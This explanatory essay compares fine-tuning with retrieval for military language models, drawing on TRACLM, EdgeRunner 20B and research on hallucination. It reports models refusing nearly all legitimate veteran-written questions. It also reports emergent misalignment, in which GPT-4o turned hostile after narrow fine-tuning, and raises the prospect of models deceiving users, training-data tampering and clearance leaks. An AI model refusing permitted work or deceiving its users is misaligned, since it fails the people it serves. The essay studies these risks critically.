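Retrieval and fine-tuning differ most when a record changes. If an analyst corrects a building's entry from "naval facility" to "school", a retrieval system can use the new entry for the next question. But a model that learned the old entry during fine-tuning keeps it until someone retrains the model.

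A model trained on both outdated and corrected records may still repeat the outdated ones. If forty archived reports list a building as a naval facility and one newer report lists it as a school, training on all forty-one pushes the model mostly towards the wrong answer. A retrieval system can put the newest report first. Neither method helps if nobody has corrected the record, as was the case with the school in Minab.

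Oded Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with further training on raw text in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), using public data. Retrieval gave better answers, both for facts that were probably in the models' original training data and for new ones. The models were small by today's standards, and training works better when each fact appears in many different wordings, so a large programme of training on classified data might narrow the gap.

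Stackpole wants to use both training and retrieval. His system must find the relevant classified documents and cite them, and may not answer from memory. But if that restriction worked perfectly, there would be little reason to put secret facts into the model's memory. Training would still help the model understand what it retrieves, since a model that doesn't know what Class V means may misread a page that uses the term. But for that purpose developers mostly need doctrine and manuals, and the Army publishes thousands of those.

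### TRACLM

Ruiz and Sell built a series of models called TRACLM from such publications. They downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents, about 82 million tokens of usable text. For the third version, they used a larger language model to turn the documents into roughly 500,000 questions and answers, and mixed these with 300,000 general ones. They trained Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on the mixture. The final training run took 26 hours on a single workstation.

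They tested it with MilBench, a set of five multiple-choice tests that they also built. One contains 577 questions from officer education. The others use sentences from military texts and ask, for example, which word is missing or whether one sentence could follow another. The table compares TRACLM with three general models, all in versions trained to follow instructions. The five-test averages are calculated from the published scores.

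| Model | Officer questions | Average of five Army tests | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, third version | 69.9% | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8% | 67.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.9% | 67.7% | 66.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.3% | 64.5% | 68.1% |

TRACLM is most closely comparable to Mistral's own instruction-following version, because both started from the same base model. TRACLM scored about 9 percentage points higher on the officer questions, a gap too large to explain easily by chance, so fine-tuning on military material can help.

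It is less clear how much of the gain came from the military material. TRACLM also scored 9 points higher on general knowledge, which Army manuals can hardly explain. The general questions in the mixture may have helped, or Mistral's own version may have been weak. Training the same base model on only the 300,000 general questions would have shown how much the military material added.

Llama 3, which had no special Army training, did slightly better than TRACLM on the officer questions, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A military that spends a year tuning a model may find that the next general model does as well without tuning. Supporters can reply that they would tune the next model too, which is reasonable for models of this size, since one tuning run took little more than a day.

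### EdgeRunner 20B

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger effort, in which the company EdgeRunner AI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records made from military documents and websites. The resulting model is small enough to run on a good laptop, so a unit could keep using it after losing its network connection. The team claims that the model equals or beats GPT-5, then one of the best general models, on most of the team's military tests.

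The table shows the results with both models at their medium reasoning setting.

| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | No |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | No |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Yes |

The team counts every result without a significant difference as a tie, but a small test can easily miss a real difference. On the cyber questions, the margin of error is so wide that EdgeRunner 20B might be much worse than GPT-5 or somewhat better. Across all three reasoning settings, it won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The medical result at the highest setting is hard to describe as parity, because EdgeRunner 20B made about 69 per cent more errors than GPT-5.

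Three of the four tests may also favour the team's model, because the team used software to generate them from official documents, with an adapted version of the process that had produced the training data. Officers then checked the questions, and the team removed any that closely matched the training records. All three of the model's wins came on these tests, but so did both of its losses. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth test without AI help, and EdgeRunner 20B did not win on it at any setting.

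Two omissions make the results hard to use. The published comparisons don't include military scores for gpt-oss-20b before tuning, so readers can't tell how much the 1.6 million records improved it. They also give errors only relative to GPT-5's, so a medic couldn't tell how often the model would be wrong. A model with 32 per cent more errors than GPT-5 might be wrong 1.3 per cent of the time if GPT-5 is wrong 1 per cent of the time, or 26 per cent if GPT-5 is wrong 20 per cent.

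The training runs show how sensitive the method is to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The team got its best results with a rate of one millionth or less. In two runs that differed only in this setting, raising it to ten millionths more than quadrupled the errors on the infantry questions and doubled them on the general military test. Good military data can therefore make a model worse at military questions if the learning rate is too high.

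### Refusals

Training on military data barely reduced refusals in EdgeRunner 20B. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that an AI model might classify as unsafe. The untuned gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0 per cent of them and EdgeRunner 20B, the military version, refused 96.7 per cent, a difference of less than one question. Training on doctrine evidently taught the model military facts without changing what it refuses to discuss.

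The choice of model mattered far more. Of the general models, DeepSeek R1 answered 67 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.2 answered 4 per cent. When the team changed EdgeRunner 20B to remove refusals, its answer rate rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by about 2 per cent on average.

Models probably refuse far less often in ordinary military work. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions that covers the rules for opening fire and treating detainees, found that none of 20 general models refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions. The studies' results are compatible, because the veterans deliberately wrote questions that models were likely to refuse. *ARMOR 2025* also notes that refusals tend to come in high-consequence situations, where a user most needs an answer.

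A low refusal rate is still a poor target on its own. The veterans' questions are supposed to be legitimate, so a model that answered every request, including unlawful ones, would get a perfect score. A useful measure would also count how often a model helps with requests it should refuse. Without that count, a buyer can't tell whether a model refuses less because it has better judgement or because it answers everything.

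### Missing knowledge and invented facts

Training on classified data should help most by supplying missing knowledge. If the true range of a missile appears only in secret reports, a model cannot learn it from public text. Models already have fewer gaps in their knowledge of doctrine and the laws of war. The general models in *ARMOR 2025* scored between 81 and 95 per cent without any tuning by the military, and the highest-scoring of them are now old.

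However, teaching a model new facts may make it produce false ones. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They checked which facts a Google language model could already recall, then fine-tuned it on questions with different shares of familiar and new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly. Once it had learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it could previously recall, in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned.

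One explanation is that each unknown fact trains the model to give an answer its existing knowledge doesn't support. This is a problem for the Pentagon's plan, because the model has never seen most secret facts. Gekhman and colleagues avoided much of the damage by stopping the training early, but at that point the model hadn't learned most of the new facts.

Supporters can fairly reply that the experiment used short questions about people and places, while a serious military programme would train on much more text, with each fact in several contexts. Developers could also include questions that the files don't answer and train the model to say so. EdgeRunner 20B did not get significantly worse on a public test of truthfulness after its military training, but that test covers popular misconceptions. A model can avoid those and still make up technical details, such as the range of a radar.

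One of TRACLM's answers is a small example of how hard such errors are to notice. When asked for the Army's eight principles of sustainment, the model gave a list that Ruiz and Sell credit with "perfect recall". Seven of the eight are right, but the model wrote "awareness" where the Army's manual ADP 4-0 has "integration". Ruiz and Sell, who work for the Army, seem to have missed the error, though they do warn that users should check everything the model writes.

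They also found that TRACLM sometimes identifies itself as a product of OpenAI, because the general questions in its training data contained such statements and nobody had removed them. Stackpole writes that with carefully chosen data a model "only knows what we want it to know". This can't be true of a model that also keeps what it learned from the internet, and TRACLM's developers were surprised even by what was in the data they had chosen themselves.

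### Consistency, new situations and the number of wars

Language models often change their answers when someone repeats or rewords a question, as the crisis simulations showed. Fine-tuning might help if the examples include the same question in many forms. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of military models' consistency before and after fine-tuning. MilBench records a single answer per question, so it can't measure consistency. EdgeRunner's team ran its smaller tests two or three times but published only the combined error rates, not how often the answers changed.

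The case for classified data is stronger for distribution shift. A model trained on museum and news photographs of tanks would benefit from real surveillance images taken at night, in bad weather and through camouflage. These images may be the most valuable part of the archive for recognising equipment. They help less when the enemy buys new equipment or changes how it hides the old. Much of the American archive from the past twenty-five years also concerns insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, whose way of fighting differed from that of a Chinese fleet.

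For strategic judgement, the main shortage is of wars, and more paper about the same wars doesn't remove it. Statisticians have a formula for data that comes in groups. If there are k wars with m reports each, and ρ measures how alike two reports from the same war are, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reports are worth about as much as

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose there are five wars with 10,000 reports each, and ρ is 0.1. The 50,000 reports are then worth about 50 independent ones. With a million reports from each war, they are still worth about 50, but with ten wars instead of five, the number doubles to 100.

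Reports about the same war share its enemy, terrain and politics, so after a while another report adds very little to what a model can learn about questions such as how a government will react to an ultimatum. This is much less of a problem for recognising trucks, because even one war provides thousands of different ones. Secret files can also add new cases, such as crises that the two sides settled before the public found out. Those would be more useful than more reports on Iraq, but there are probably not many of them.

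### Biased and outdated records

Training rewards a model for reproducing its data, whether or not the data is true. If a secret database lists a school as a naval facility, a well-trained model will learn to do the same. The model may then do more harm than the database did, because an analyst can check when a database entry was last updated but can't do that for what the model has learned.

Like Panda and Reddie, Lamparth blames escalation partly on the published writing about deterrence in models' training data. His Carnegie Council essay also mentions role-playing games. Classified records might help if officials are more cautious in private, because the minutes of their meetings would then contain more restraint than published strategy does. This is speculation, but developers could test it by running the same crisis simulation before and after training a model on those records.

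Classified archives have their own biases. Intelligence agencies write many more reports about what an enemy might be planning than about the days when it did nothing. A model trained on those reports may predict attacks too often. Labelling each warning with what happened afterwards would help developers correct for this, but someone would have to label many years of files.

### Changes outside the task

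Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the code was the same but the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

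The experiment with insecure code suggests that the apparent purpose of a training example can matter as much as its content. It doesn't show that learning about war makes a model hostile, and military files differ from insecure code. But plans for deceiving an enemy are a normal part of military work, and it is an open question whether training on thousands of them would make a model more willing to deceive its own users. The Pentagon should answer that question before it deploys a model trained on such plans.

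Standard tests may not reveal a change of this kind. EdgeRunner 20B kept its scores on six general tests, apart from a drop in school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting. Those tests mostly measure knowledge and skill, so a model could pass them all while giving worse advice about when to deceive an ally.

Training on classified data also doesn't remove the risk that an enemy will tamper with the model's training data or find inputs that mislead it.

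### Who may see what the model has learned

Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that classified information was unlikely to become public, because the models would be versions made only for the military. He was more worried about it spreading inside the Pentagon. Engadget explains that if the whole department used one model, staff could get information from it that they aren't cleared to see.

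A computer system can check a classified document's label before opening the file, but a model's weights have no such labels. Once training has mixed thousands of documents into the same weights, nobody can isolate the part that holds one secret and restrict access to it. An officer with a low clearance who asks an innocent question about a port might get an answer that draws on an informant's report. If the answer doesn't quote the report, a program that searches for copied text won't detect the leak.

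Stackpole's isolated network can stop a secret from reaching the internet, but it doesn't solve this problem, because everybody who might receive the secret improperly is already on the network.

Training a separate model for each level of clearance works when there are only a few levels, but many secrets have extra restrictions that limit access to people on a particular project. Ten such restrictions allow up to 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of access. Few organisations would use them all, but even fifty separate models would be expensive to train and keep up to date. Retrieval is easier because developers can train one model on material that all its users may see, and the software can then fetch only the documents that the person asking has permission to read.

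Unclassified documents can reveal classified information when combined, a risk Ruiz and Sell call "classification by compilation". For example, a unit's fuel orders, its leave dates and a road closure may each be unclassified, but together they may show when the unit will move. A person would have to find and connect all three, while a model could do so in one answer, even if nobody had asked for classified information. Ruiz and Sell think TRACLM is very unlikely to produce classified content because it was trained only on public texts, but they ask other researchers to measure the risk of compilation.

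Fortune (2026) describes a group of companies that already sell tools to help agencies use language models without training exposing information to people who should not see it. The founder of one estimates the market at about two billion dollars, though he has an interest in a high figure.

All these controls depend on correct labels. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will test AI for managing its classification process. According to a memo on the trial, outdated procedures are to blame for "dysfunction". Better labels would make both methods safer. But if the software gives a secret report too low a label, a retrieval system can stop showing the report as soon as somebody notices, while a model trained on it would need retraining.

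### Do errors persist whatever the data?

Lamparth claims that errors "persist regardless of specialized (or classified) training data". The available results are consistent with this. TRACLM still got 30 per cent of the officer questions wrong, and no published military model is close to error-free.

More training on the same material also seems to stop helping soon. EdgeRunner trained one model on a single pass through the military data and its final model on ten passes. On the 5,000-question test, the single-pass model made only about 2 per cent more errors than the final one, a difference within the margin of error. New data might still have helped, so this only weakly supports Lamparth.

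Fine-tuning still helps on tasks like the officer questions. TRACLM's error rate on them was 30 per cent, about a quarter lower than the 39 per cent for Mistral's version, and a commander would want that improvement even though errors persist. Lamparth's sentence can easily mislead readers into thinking that fine-tuning doesn't help, because it is true of almost any training.

Lamparth doesn't go that far. He objects that training produces a tendency, not a guarantee, because of how fine-tuning works. Using classified data doesn't change this, since classified examples shift the weights in the same way as public ones.

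The measured gains also concern the easier part of his argument. MilBench and EdgeRunner's tests measure knowledge of what the manuals contain. A model can learn that a plan needs a reserve and still fail to detect that a particular enemy is trying to lure the reserve out. Fine-tuning may improve that kind of judgement too, but these tests don't measure it.

### A test that would tell us more

The Pentagon could compare three versions of one model: the original, one trained on unclassified military texts, and one trained on those texts plus classified files. Each version would answer the same questions with and without retrieval. The results would show what training on the classified files adds beyond the unclassified texts, and whether the original model does just as well when it can retrieve the files.

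The test questions should cover the weaknesses as well as the facts. Some should be about records corrected after training ended, to see whether the model repeats the old entry. Others should have no answer in the files, so that the right response is "I don't know". The testers should also reword questions, mix unlawful requests with lawful ones, and log in with a low clearance to ask about material above it.

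The test also needs enough questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent, testers would need about 3,200 questions for each version if every version got different ones. They would usually need fewer if all versions got the same questions. With 142 questions, the number in EdgeRunner's cyber test, they would miss such an improvement most of the time.

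The Pentagon could publish this comparison without revealing secrets. Ruiz and Sell publish their test scores but keep the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. EdgeRunner lets American service members and civil servants ask to audit its tests. An independent group with clearances could write the classified questions, mark the answers and release only the error rates for each version. Because the Pentagon plans to start with unclassified data, it could publish the first half of the comparison before any model is trained on classified data.
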